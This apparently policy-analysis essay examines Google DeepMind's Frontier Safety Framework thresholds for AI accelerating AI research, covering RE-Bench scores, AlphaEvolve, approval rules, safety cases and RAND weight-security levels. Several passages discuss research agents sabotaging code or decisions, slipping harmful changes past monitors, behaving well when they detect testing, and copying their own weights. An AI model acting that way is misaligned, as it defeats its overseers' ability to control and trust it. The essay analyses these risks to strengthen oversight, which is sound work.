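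How the AI agents compared with human experts depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours for each task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents quickly found good ideas that were easy to try but then gained little from extra time, while the experts kept learning about the problem. Actual AI research takes months, so a high score on a task of a few hours doesn't show whether agents can match experts over that length of time.

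Google has published results on this test for several generations of Gemini:

| Model | RE-Bench result | Google's verdict on the AI research thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Best runs reached 50 to 125 percent of the best human solutions, on five of the seven tasks | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Average of 1.04 on the human-normalised scale | Below the alert threshold |
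| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Average of 1.27 on the same scale | Below the alert threshold |

The first row comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and the averages come from its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because a model's best run can be much better than its average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the expert reference solutions on RE-Bench on average, with a score of 1.27, but did not set off an early warning. The alert threshold must be above that score, but a reader who doesn't know how far above cannot tell whether the model was close to it. Google explained in the Gemini 2.5 report that it had set the threshold high because models might reach human-level scores on RE-Bench years before they could carry out long research projects in a real setting. The results for 2024 support that caution. However, the average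 score rose by 0.23 between two models released about three months apart.

An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. When asked to speed up a training script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution cut it to 94. A model that is twice as good as an expert at one common job could be very useful to a laboratory, even if it is mediocre at the others. This is a reason to read the scores task by task and to ask how much of the laboratory's time that job takes up, which benchmarks can't measure.

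A low score on RE-Bench is fairly good evidence that a model is far from the thresholds, because a model that cannot improve a training script in a day is unlikely to double the pace of AI progress. High scores are much harder to interpret. All seven tasks have a clear goal and a quick, automatic score, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding which goals are worth pursuing and working out whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a mistake in testing it. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so later models may have learned about them in training.

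For the automation level, a test of whether AI can invent and develop new methods is more relevant. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, and answers the title's question with "No". This is evidence that AI has not reached the automation level, at least if that level requires a system that can replace every team. It is much weaker evidence about the acceleration level, because a laboratory could double its pace with AI that does most of the routine work and leaves the new ideas to people.

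Google DeepMind's newest published assessment, in the Gemini 4 Argon report of October 2026, goes beyond individual tests. The company assessed the model against the critical capability levels, then added what it calls a holistic assessment of AI research risks. The holistic assessment found that humans were still involved and that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration.

The findings are evidence that the model has not reached either level, but they do not show whether it was near enough to warrant an alert. A laboratory that has automated half the steps in its research may speed up only a little while people still do the slow steps, then a great deal once AI takes over one or two more. If a project takes ten weeks and AI removes nearly all the time from steps that used to take five, the project becomes only about twice as fast. Removing another four weeks makes it about ten times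 as fast. The number of steps people still do, and how long those steps take, would therefore give better early warning than the overall pace of research.

### AlphaEvolve and AI-written code

Google has also published some direct evidence of AI speeding up the company's own work. The clearest example is AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve computer programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one of the basic calculations used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The system also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

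The two training figures show why a large speedup to one calculation can make little difference overall. A calculation that becomes 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that saves only 1 percent of total training time, the calculation must have originally accounted for about a twentieth of the total, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 percent.

It's possible to estimate roughly how much progress a saving of this size is worth. Cutting training time by 1 percent is like having 1 percent more computing power. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it grows by 1 percent in a little over a day:

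log(1.01) ÷ log(24) ≈ 0.003 years, or about 1.1 days

So this improvement moved Gemini forward once, by about a day. To double the pace of progress this way alone, AI would have to supply another 24-fold gain every year, which would take more than 300 improvements of the same size. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saved, which Google DeepMind put at weeks of expert work reduced to days of automated experiments. That saving could matter more than the 1 percent improvement if a shortage of skilled engineers is holding research back.

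AlphaEvolve shows that a Gemini model has helped make Gemini training more efficient. This meets a literal reading of the first half of the acceleration level's definition, since Google has used the model to accelerate AI development. It falls far short of the second half, which requires AI progress as a whole to speed up substantially, so it does not prove that Google passed the threshold in 2025.

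The share of code written by AI is weaker evidence, although companies cite it more often. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, he said that well over 30 percent of the code engineers checked in involved AI suggestions they had accepted. But in June 2025, he estimated on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI had increased the company's engineering speed by about 10 percent.

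These figures cover all of Google, including people who work on maps and advertising, so they reveal little about AI research. They are still useful because they show how loosely the share of code written by AI is connected to speed. Some of that code is code engineers could have typed quickly themselves. Engineers also have to check what the AI produces, and they spend time on design, meetings and waiting for results. A rise from 30 percent to 90 percent would surely matter, but nobody could convert it into a rate of AI progress without measuring the rest of the work.

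Statements from Google in November 2026 suggest a bigger role for AI than these older figures do. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, AI agents now control part of Google DeepMind's computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The company has not disclosed what share of the budget the agents control. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and said that it had contributed to faster releases.

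This seems to conflict with the finding, published a month earlier, of no significant acceleration, but the two may be compatible. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and ordinary coding help would meet that description. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu also said full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Faster releases are poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can release twice as many models with half as much improvement in each. Google's agents may also have become much more useful after the company did its assessment.

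Still, an executive's remark on a podcast and a formal safety finding should eventually agree, and Google DeepMind can use the special rule on internal evidence to reconcile them. The most useful facts would be how much of the research computing budget the agents control, how often their experiments lead to changes in the final model, and how those experiments compare with the ones that people choose. If agents control 2 percent of the budget, the company is mainly experimenting with giving them independence, but if they control half and do as well as the human researchers, it would be much harder to maintain that research has not accelerated significantly.

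### Faster than what?

Even with full access to the company's records, an assessor would have to choose a baseline, because Google DeepMind refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic's policy is more specific. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold applies when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

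The estimated speedup depends heavily on the baseline, as METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the best models had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Measured against those earlier years, the recent pace would be nearly four times as fast. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI looked at the best models from all companies, while METR looked at one company.

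The same events could therefore support an answer of two or nearly four. Google DeepMind's old baseline of 2020 to 2024 falls mostly in the slower period, so it would make the acceleration level easier to reach than METR's baseline would. But if the jump in 2024 came from new training methods and more spending, with little help from AI, METR's baseline isolates AI's contribution better because it includes that jump. Assessors should choose a baseline before looking at the results.

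Google DeepMind's definition requires that the acceleration result from the use of the model, so an assessor also has to separate AI's contribution from other causes, which is difficult. METR judged that AI probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.6 times its earlier level. If the true speed-up was only 1.3 times, the same share would give less than 1.2. An assessor could reasonably call the first increase substantial but not the second.

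Comparing with the past can also miss AI's contribution altogether. Suppose easy improvements are running out, so progress without AI would fall to 70 percent of its old rate. If AI restores the old rate, the laboratory is progressing about 1.4 times as fast as it would without AI, but its progress hasn't accelerated from historical rates, so the model wouldn't reach the acceleration level under the current wording.

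To measure what AI adds, a company could have some teams work without it for a while, or randomly assign similar projects to people with and without AI. Such experiments would give a much clearer answer about particular tasks, but they would be expensive for a whole laboratory, and the teams without AI would still benefit from discoveries made by the teams with it. Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is cheaper, but people are poor judges of this. In a randomised trial that METR ran with experienced software developers in early 2025, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

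Measuring overall pace also takes time, because capabilities advance in jumps as companies release new models. A good quarter may reflect one successful model. Waiting a year gives a more reliable estimate, but if the pace has doubled, that year will include two years of progress at the old rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows how much uncertainty can remain even after an investigation with unusually good access.

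An assessor at Google would probably face a range like that one. They could conclude that something had probably changed, but not whether progress had doubled. If Google DeepMind followed its usual practice for doubtful cases, it would prepare a safety case and stronger security without waiting for a year of data to confirm the speed-up.

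## What Google DeepMind says it will do when a threshold is near or reached

### From an alert to a response plan

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines it more closely, with help from internal and outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The company defines this plan in version 3.1 as preparation for future models reaching the critical level. For example, if a Gemini model reached the alert threshold for AI research in March, the plan might list the controls on research agents that have to work before the model's successor arrives in the autumn.

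The company treats any model below the critical and tracked levels as safe enough to release and develop further, even if it has passed an alert threshold. This has already happened in cybersecurity, with Gemini 3 Pro and then, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An alert for AI research would presumably work the same way.

For a model still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind's plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. Its example for such a model in version 3.0 was more cautious, which was to add capability assessments. Moving the threshold makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, as RE-Bench may have. However, it is safe only if the remaining gap is larger than the progress the company will make before the next assessment.

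Suppose assessors could score models on a scale where the critical level is 100, and each model scored 10 points higher than the one before. An alert threshold of 85 would give enough warning, because a model at 84 would be followed by one at 94, still below the critical level. If AI then sped up research so that each model gained 20 points, a model at 84 would set off no alert and its successor would be at 104. Anyone who wants to raise an alert threshold for AI research should therefore estimate how much the next model will gain, because it may gain more than the last one did.

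### Building safeguards and arguing that they work

Once a model reaches a critical level, its safeguards have to be good enough to justify using it. For AI research, Google DeepMind lists safeguards such as limiting what the model can do, monitoring it and escalating problems to people, auditing its work, and training it to follow its developers' intentions. It would also add measures against large-scale misuse by outsiders. Protecting the model's weights from theft is a separate requirement with its own security levels.

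These are only examples, and the company may wait until a model reaches the level before choosing the actual safeguards. Waiting is understandable, because nobody knows in 2026 exactly which controls will work on a much more capable model. But it means outsiders cannot check in advance whether the company is ready.

Staff then test the safeguards, partly by trying to defeat them, and write a residual risk assessment. This is an estimate of the risk that remains after the company has applied everything it planned. It may cover:

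- how likely it is that outsiders, or the model itself, could get around the safeguards, and how bad the result would be
- how much more capable the model might become after the assessment
- how widely people will use the model
- how often this model or similar ones have misbehaved.

The second matters a lot for AI research because a team can give an agent better tools every few weeks without retraining the model.

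Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind adds a safety case for a model at a critical level to the residual risk assessment that models at tracked levels also need. In version 3.0, the safety case was the whole assessment. Version 3.1 also drops the words "for example" that introduced the conditions for accepting a model in version 3.0. With those words in place, the company could have accepted a model on other grounds.

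The main condition is still that Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk "acceptable", which it does not define with a number. It also says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Version 1.0 described a stricter option, in which the company would set a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, aiming to keep incidents below an amount specified in advance, and would deploy the model only after tests showed that the safeguards met the target. Such a target is hard to apply to AI research, where a single act of sabotage could do severe harm and go unnoticed. Its advantage is that people set it before they know the test results, when they have less reason to make it lenient.

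Google DeepMind has weakened its commitment to revisit the safety case. In version 2.0, it wrote that it "will" update the case after release, using new attempts to defeat the safeguards and revised ideas about how harm could occur. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it wrote that it "may" do so in response to what it learns from monitoring. If staff make a material update, they must submit it for review.

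### Which uses need approval

Google DeepMind has changed the list of uses that need approval in every version:

| Version | Uses that need approval once a model reaches an AI research threshold | What the approving body reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None tied to a threshold; the company listed four possible levels of safeguards | A safety case, at one of the four levels |
| 2.0 | Release to the general public | Safety case |
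| 3.0 | Any external release, and large-scale internal use | Safety case |
| 3.1 | Any external release except as noted below, and high-risk internal use | Residual risk assessment and safety case |

Version 1.0 had four deployment levels, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 meant ordinary safety training and filters, and level 1 meant the industry's usual safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous ability. Level 2 required a safety case, with the target described above. Level 3 meant preventing access to the ability altogether, which the company called an open research problem. The company deferred matching these levels to the thresholds, so a model could have reached the acceleration threshold without anyone knowing which deployment level applied.

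Google DeepMind solved that problem in version 2.0 by applying the level 2 process to every critical level. But version 2.0 required approval only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. Google could have given a model at the acceleration level to a hundred selected companies without an approved safety case. Version 2.0 also left out version 1.0's controls on large-scale internal use, which were monitoring and logging at level 2 and tight restrictions at level 3. When Google DeepMind extended the process to internal use in version 3.0, it was partly returning to an earlier idea, this time with a requirement for approval.

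The change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal use in version 3.1 matters because the two terms cover different uses. If 50,000 Google employees use a model to summarise their email, the use is large-scale but probably not high-risk, whereas ten engineers letting agents design and run the experiments for the next Gemini model is a small but clearly high-risk use. The company's glossary gives automating AI research as an example of high-risk use, so that use itself needs approval once a model reaches either AI research threshold.

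This rule applies only to AI research and misalignment. A model that reaches the critical level for cyberattacks needs a safety case before external release but not before internal use, because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. Those controls would do little to stop a misaligned research agent, which could cause harm even if every employee followed the rules.

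The exception in the table covers low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. The company can skip the full assessment for these releases, but the approving body must still accept the risk on the assumption that the model has reached a critical level. If the model has in fact reached a critical level, the decision must still include a safety case.

Google DeepMind may still have to assess a model that it releases only to a restricted group. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. Under version 2.0 of the framework, such a release would not have needed an approved safety case even if the model had reached a critical level. Under version 3.1, it is an external deployment, and the company could skip the assessment only if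 the group was small and the approving body accepted the risk under the worst-case assumption.

The number of testers is a poor measure of the risk that a model will accelerate AI research. A dozen people at another laboratory with 10,000 chips could do far more AI research with a model than a thousand people with ordinary accounts. Anyone deciding whether such a release is low-risk should ask how much computing power the testers have and what they plan to do with it.

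### The earlier stage for misalignment

The approving body can become involved sooner when a model reaches the tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model at this level does not need a safety case, but Google DeepMind requires approval of a residual risk assessment before releasing the model externally or using it in a high-risk internal deployment.

This partly makes up for the acceleration level's dependence on past use. If a new model is stealthy enough to reach the tracked level, the company has to approve it before using it to automate AI research. A new model that is very good at research but not at evading oversight would still not need approval.

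The company can accept the risk at this level if it shows that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level. It can also do so if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make misalignment dangerous, in which case it may not need new safeguards. The second route is questionable because a model at this level may detect when people are testing it and behave well for that reason. Evidence from real work that the model had no reason to mistake for a test would be more convincing.

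In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended that AI developers meet a stricter standard, a safety case that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Evidence that a model seemed well-intentioned would therefore not have been enough. A developer could show either that the model was not capable enough to succeed or that an automated monitor would catch it. The second argument had to hold up in a control evaluation, in which testers check whether the safeguards would stop a model that was deliberately working against them.

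But that was a proposal for the future. The current commitments have weaker evidence requirements, though they are firmer about what Google DeepMind will do. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it "will" add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It does not say how often it will reassess the risk.

The tracked level has no alert threshold below it. Google DeepMind tests how close a model is to that level, but it has committed to drawing up a response plan in advance only for the critical levels. The safeguards might therefore not be ready when a model reaches the tracked level.

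### Who decides

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might review and approve response plans: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The list began with "such as" and joined the names with "and/or", so it was not clear which of them would decide. For safety cases, the company referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body". The AGI Safety Council was also to periodically review how the company was applying the framework.

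Version 3.0 dropped all three names, and since then "the appropriate governance function" has decided whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also dropped the sentence requiring approval of response plans. Under the current wording, approval is clearly required only for deploying a model that has reached a critical or tracked level. A plan that only raises an alert threshold may not need to go to a governance body, even though it could delay every later step.

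Version 3.1 has a short governance section that describes legal, compliance and safety reviews, procedures for escalating problems, and clearly allocated responsibilities, but the company does not publish who holds which responsibility. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that readers still cannot tell who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams inside the company disagree. Google may well have good answers, and companies have legitimate reasons to reorganise committees without rewriting a public document. But without names, an outsider who doubts an approval cannot check whether the approvers were independent of the people who wanted it.

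DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and policy work. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The move could instead make the team more independent, since it would no longer answer to the managers who build Gemini. Google DeepMind does not state in the framework whether this team has any part in approving deployments, so it is hard to know how much the move matters.

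### An example: a research agent for the Gemini teams

Suppose Google DeepMind finds in June that a Gemini model has doubled the pace of the company's AI research, so the model has reached the acceleration level. In July, managers want to run a research agent based on the model across all the Gemini training teams. The agent would propose experiments, write and run the code using part of the company's computing budget, and recommend changes to the next Gemini model.

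The managers first have to decide whether this is high-risk internal deployment. It clearly is, because the agent would automate AI research. It would be less clear if they called the agent an assistant and had a person approve each experiment. It would then help to check how often reviewers change or reject the agent's proposals. If reviewers approve 99 percent of its experiments after a few seconds' thought, the work is automated in practice.

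A model can reach the acceleration level only if some teams are already using it. Google DeepMind requires approval before a high-risk internal deployment, but does not explain what happens to one already under way. The cautious reading is that the existing use needs approval too.

Staff should already have a response plan from when an earlier model, or this one, reached the alert threshold. They now have to write a residual risk assessment and a safety case. The safety case might start with what the agent has access to. For example, the agent may be able to edit training code and start experiments, but not change the safety tests or copy the weights. Staff would then explain how the agent could sabotage code, research or decisions, and give evidence that the safeguards would prevent this.

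Google DeepMind already produces some of the necessary evidence. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a list of its key assumptions, and a separate alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. A safety case for the research agent could use similar material, but it would have to address the agent's actual job and permissions.

Some of the evidence would probably come from simulated sabotage. Suppose testers try 200 times to slip a harmful change past the safeguards, and the safeguards catch 190 of them, or 95 percent. That sounds good, but if the agent made one attempt a week for a year and each had the same chance of success, the probability that the safeguards would catch them all is only about 7 percent:

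0.95^52 ≈ 0.07

If the company instead shut the agent down the first time it caught an attempt, a harmful change would get through only if the first attempt succeeded, which has a probability of 5 percent. The safety case therefore needs to cover what people will do after an alarm as well as how often the alarm works. The approving body would still have to decide whether 5 percent is acceptable, and the framework gives no figure to compare it with. The body would also have to judge whether the testers were as inventive as the agent might be.

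A convincing argument about sabotage would still not address structural risk, which increases the better the agent works. A safety case is supposed to cover the severe risks associated with the critical level, and Google DeepMind counts structural risk among them. But monitoring, audits and limited permissions mostly address misuse and misalignment, and version 3.1 lists no safeguard designed for structural risk. Google DeepMind would therefore have to argue that the faster pace of AI research is tolerable, or propose using the agent less.

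The unnamed governance function then decides, and it would be under strong pressure to approve. Turing Post, citing The Information, quotes a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to "turn our models into primary developers", with AI that can improve itself as the ultimate aim. The research agent is just what Brin asked for. This pressure is a good reason to want at least one reviewer who does not depend on the Gemini teams' success, though it doesn't mean the reviewers would approve a bad safety case.

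An approval would cover the use of the agent but not the next Gemini model, even if the agent did most of the work on that model, because Google DeepMind does not require a review of deployment safeguards for further development. The next model would come up for review when the company wanted to release it or use it for high-risk work, if it had reached a critical or tracked level by then.

The deployment may also grow beyond what its safety case covers. Suppose the agent controls 5 percent of the research computing budget when the reviewers approve it, and 40 percent a year later. Google DeepMind says it may update safety cases based on "post-market monitoring" and information about incidents, but an internal agent never reaches a market, and its growing role would not count as an incident. The reviewers could attach conditions to their approval, so that it lapses if, for example, the agent's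 share of the budget passes 10 percent, the agent gains permission to change safety tests, or a new model replaces the one they assessed.

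## Security levels and the call for industry-wide adoption

Monitoring, audits and limits on a model's permissions work only while Google controls the model, so Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security against weight theft for each critical capability level. Its highest recommendations are for AI research, with SL3 at the acceleration level and SL4 at the automation level. But the company argues that such security does society little good unless the whole industry adopts it, which leaves open what Google will do if its rivals don't.

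### Which attackers each level should stop

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defines a security level to match each group. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or staging an armed break-in.

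| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; requiring several people to approve sensitive access |
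| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolating the weights; limiting in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because capable attackers will probably get through some of them.

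The attackers change from criminals and employees at SL3 to states at SL4. State hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the most critical protections built into hardware rather than left to software.

One security measure is to limit how fast data can leave. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If only one megabyte a second can get out, a thief needs about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit would be very useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would badly disrupt that work without stopping thieves.

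They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed that RAND's measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2, even with full information.

Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures. This is reasonable, because RAND itself warned against treating the lists as a compliance standard and good defences change quickly. But it means that an outsider can't establish that Google is at SL3 by checking its measures against a list. Reaching SL3 depends on whether a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee would fail to get the model weights, and the best evidence would be the results of serious attempts by skilled testers.

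### Why AI research gets the highest levels

Google DeepMind introduced these recommendations in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and has kept them since. It reasons that someone who stole a model at the acceleration level could use it to develop still more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. At the automation level, it thinks theft could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving AI in the thief's hands.

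The company weighs these dangers against the harm security can do to innovation. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends its own level, SL2+, for models that reach the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. SL2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. The company accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects defences to improve as well and concludes that higher security is probably not worth its drawbacks. Full automation of AI research is the only threshold for which it recommends exceptional security despite "substantial innovation costs".

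RAND's description of SL4 would require a company to ban unauthorised devices, audit the source code of the hardware its staff use, and let the security team refuse to compromise when other departments object. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. To meet that limit, a laboratory where hundreds of researchers adjust and study the newest model would have to reorganise much of its work.

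A slower laboratory would also fall behind its rivals. If SL4 slowed Google's research by 15 percent and its rivals kept their current pace, Google would lose almost two months of progress relative to them each year. Automation might reduce the delay, since AI researchers could work inside an isolated network that human researchers would find intolerable. But those AI researchers would then be insiders with access close to the weights.

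RAND did not design its security scale for a model that tries to copy its own weights. Google DeepMind acknowledges the poor fit but uses the scale because it knows of no better reference. For a research agent with permission to start training runs, the protections against insiders matter most, because the agent is already inside the outer defences.

SL3 seems too weak for the acceleration level. Most of Google DeepMind's AI research scenarios involve well-resourced actors. States fit that description best, but SL3 is meant to stop only criminals and insiders. It would make it harder for an employee to sell the weights to a state, but it would not stop a capable intelligence agency from stealing them directly.

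Google DeepMind responds that the weights are worth less without the workflows built around them. A thief would need some time to rebuild those workflows. However, the software that connects the models is probably much smaller than the weights, and RAND points out that small pieces of information are easier to steal. An attacker who can copy terabytes of weights could probably take the software too.

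If much of the value lies outside the weights, it makes sense to protect more than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes a parallel set of five security levels for the methods and know-how that improve AI. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

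A model that accelerates AI research would produce more of these insights. If a Gemini research agent discovered a training method that halved the cost of the next model, a rival state could benefit from a short description of the method without having the agent's weights. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels for AI research concern protecting weights, so reaching SL4 would not by itself prevent this.

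### What is publicly known about Google's security

AI companies do not publicly state which level they have reached, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Google DeepMind describes its measures as state of the art and says that Google tests its infrastructure by trying to break into it. It adds that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels, but it does not state which level it has reached. The company has also not had to demonstrate SL3 under the framework, because it has not found that any Gemini model reached the acceleration level.

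Older evidence gives reason for caution about the whole industry. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also listed Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In Operation Aurora, reported in 2010, hackers used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. Google has had many years to improve since then. But according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years, so the lack of any known theft of Gemini's weights is only weak evidence that they are safe.

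Some of RAND's measures for the highest level could take years to put in place, and SL4 may require changes to how companies set up their data centres. Google DeepMind allows itself to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific protections, which would be too late for any that involve rebuilding. If reaching SL4 takes two years, the company has to begin two years before it expects AI to replace its research teams. It is therefore more useful today to ask whether Google has begun that work than whether it has reached SL4.

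### The argument that everyone has to do it

In its February 2025 post announcing version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" and urged developers to work towards common standards. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all of them acted, but each has too little reason to act alone. Version 1.0 contained no statement that safeguards depend on industry-wide adoption.

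In versions 2.0 and 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and that otherwise they will be "of limited social utility". In version 3.1, this statement appears in the section on misuse, but a footnote extends it to AI research. The recommendation of SL4 for the automation level also has its own condition, that it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The SL3 recommendation has no such condition, but the general statement covers both levels, so the difference is only one of emphasis.

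Google DeepMind has also applied the argument beyond theft. In version 2.0, it wrote that dealing with AI systems that deliberately undermine human control requires safeguards on every system with critical capabilities. In the overview of version 3.1, it wrote that society benefits much less from "certain mitigations" if only some developers adopt them, but it did not list them. The phrase could include monitoring of internal research agents. The argument is weaker for such monitoring, because a monitor that stops a Gemini agent from sabotaging Google's research prevents that harm whatever other companies do.

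For theft, a simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one theft occurs is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

| Developers that cut their own risk to 2 percent | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One | 37% |
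| Two | 23% |
| All three | 6% |

If Google alone improves its security, it pays the full cost, and the risk to society falls by 12 percentage points to 37 percent. The remaining risk supports the company's view that one developer can't solve the problem. But the reduction is substantial, and "limited social utility" understates it.

The benefit of one developer's security equals the reduction in its own risk, multiplied by the chance that nobody steals from the others:

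(0.20 − 0.02) × 0.8² ≈ 0.12

The calculation multiplies by the second term because Google's security affects whether any theft occurs only if the other developers keep their weights safe. When both rivals have cut their risk to 2 percent, the same effort by Google lowers the chance of any theft by about 17 percentage points. Security therefore helps more when others have it too, but in this example Google still gets two thirds of the maximum benefit by acting alone.

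Google DeepMind's argument becomes stronger with more developers. If there were ten, each with a 20 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 89 percent, and Google could reduce it by only about 2 points by improving its own security. But if Google is the only developer with such a model, its own security cuts the risk by 18 points, from 20 percent to 2 percent. The argument is therefore weakest for the leading developer, which is also the most likely to reach a new threshold first.

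The assumption that the thefts are independent may overstate the benefit of unilateral action. A state that wants any one lab's research model will attack the easiest target. If Google improves its security and two rivals stay vulnerable, the state may attack one of them instead, and the overall risk would hardly change. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any additional harm from a second theft. If two hostile states each stole a model, the result would probably be worse than if only one did. Google's improvement lowers the expected number of thefts from 0.6 a year to 0.42, a reduction of 30 percent regardless of what its rivals do.

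The calculation also leaves out what Google loses by moving first. That loss could explain the company's appeal to the industry better than the limited benefit to society does. If every developer adopted SL4 at the same time, they would all slow down, and none would lose its position to the others.

### A call for coordination or a reason to do less

The more charitable interpretation is that Google DeepMind is trying to get everyone to adopt strong security. It could have left out its demanding recommendations, and in the February 2025 post it asked other developers to start early because such security takes time to build. A company looking only for an excuse would have had little reason to recommend SL4.

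The other interpretation is that the company has prepared a justification for not following its own recommendation. It recommends SL4 but has not promised to adopt it, even on the condition that others do. It also has not defined who belongs to "the frontier AI field". If a single careless developer could keep the condition from being met, the recommendation might never apply to Google.

The rules for accepting a model's risk partly support this interpretation. Under version 3.1, a model at either AI research threshold meets the security condition if its weights have the recommended level of protection. It also meets the condition if Google DeepMind otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". The company can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights publicly outweigh the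 risks.

Suppose Google and two rivals all have models that can replace their research teams, and all three protect those models at SL3. Google could cite its rivals' security level as a reason to accept SL3, although it recommends SL4. If the rivals had similar rules, each could do the same, and all three would stay at SL3 while following their own policies. Other companies' commitments also take competitors into account, so this is a practical concern.

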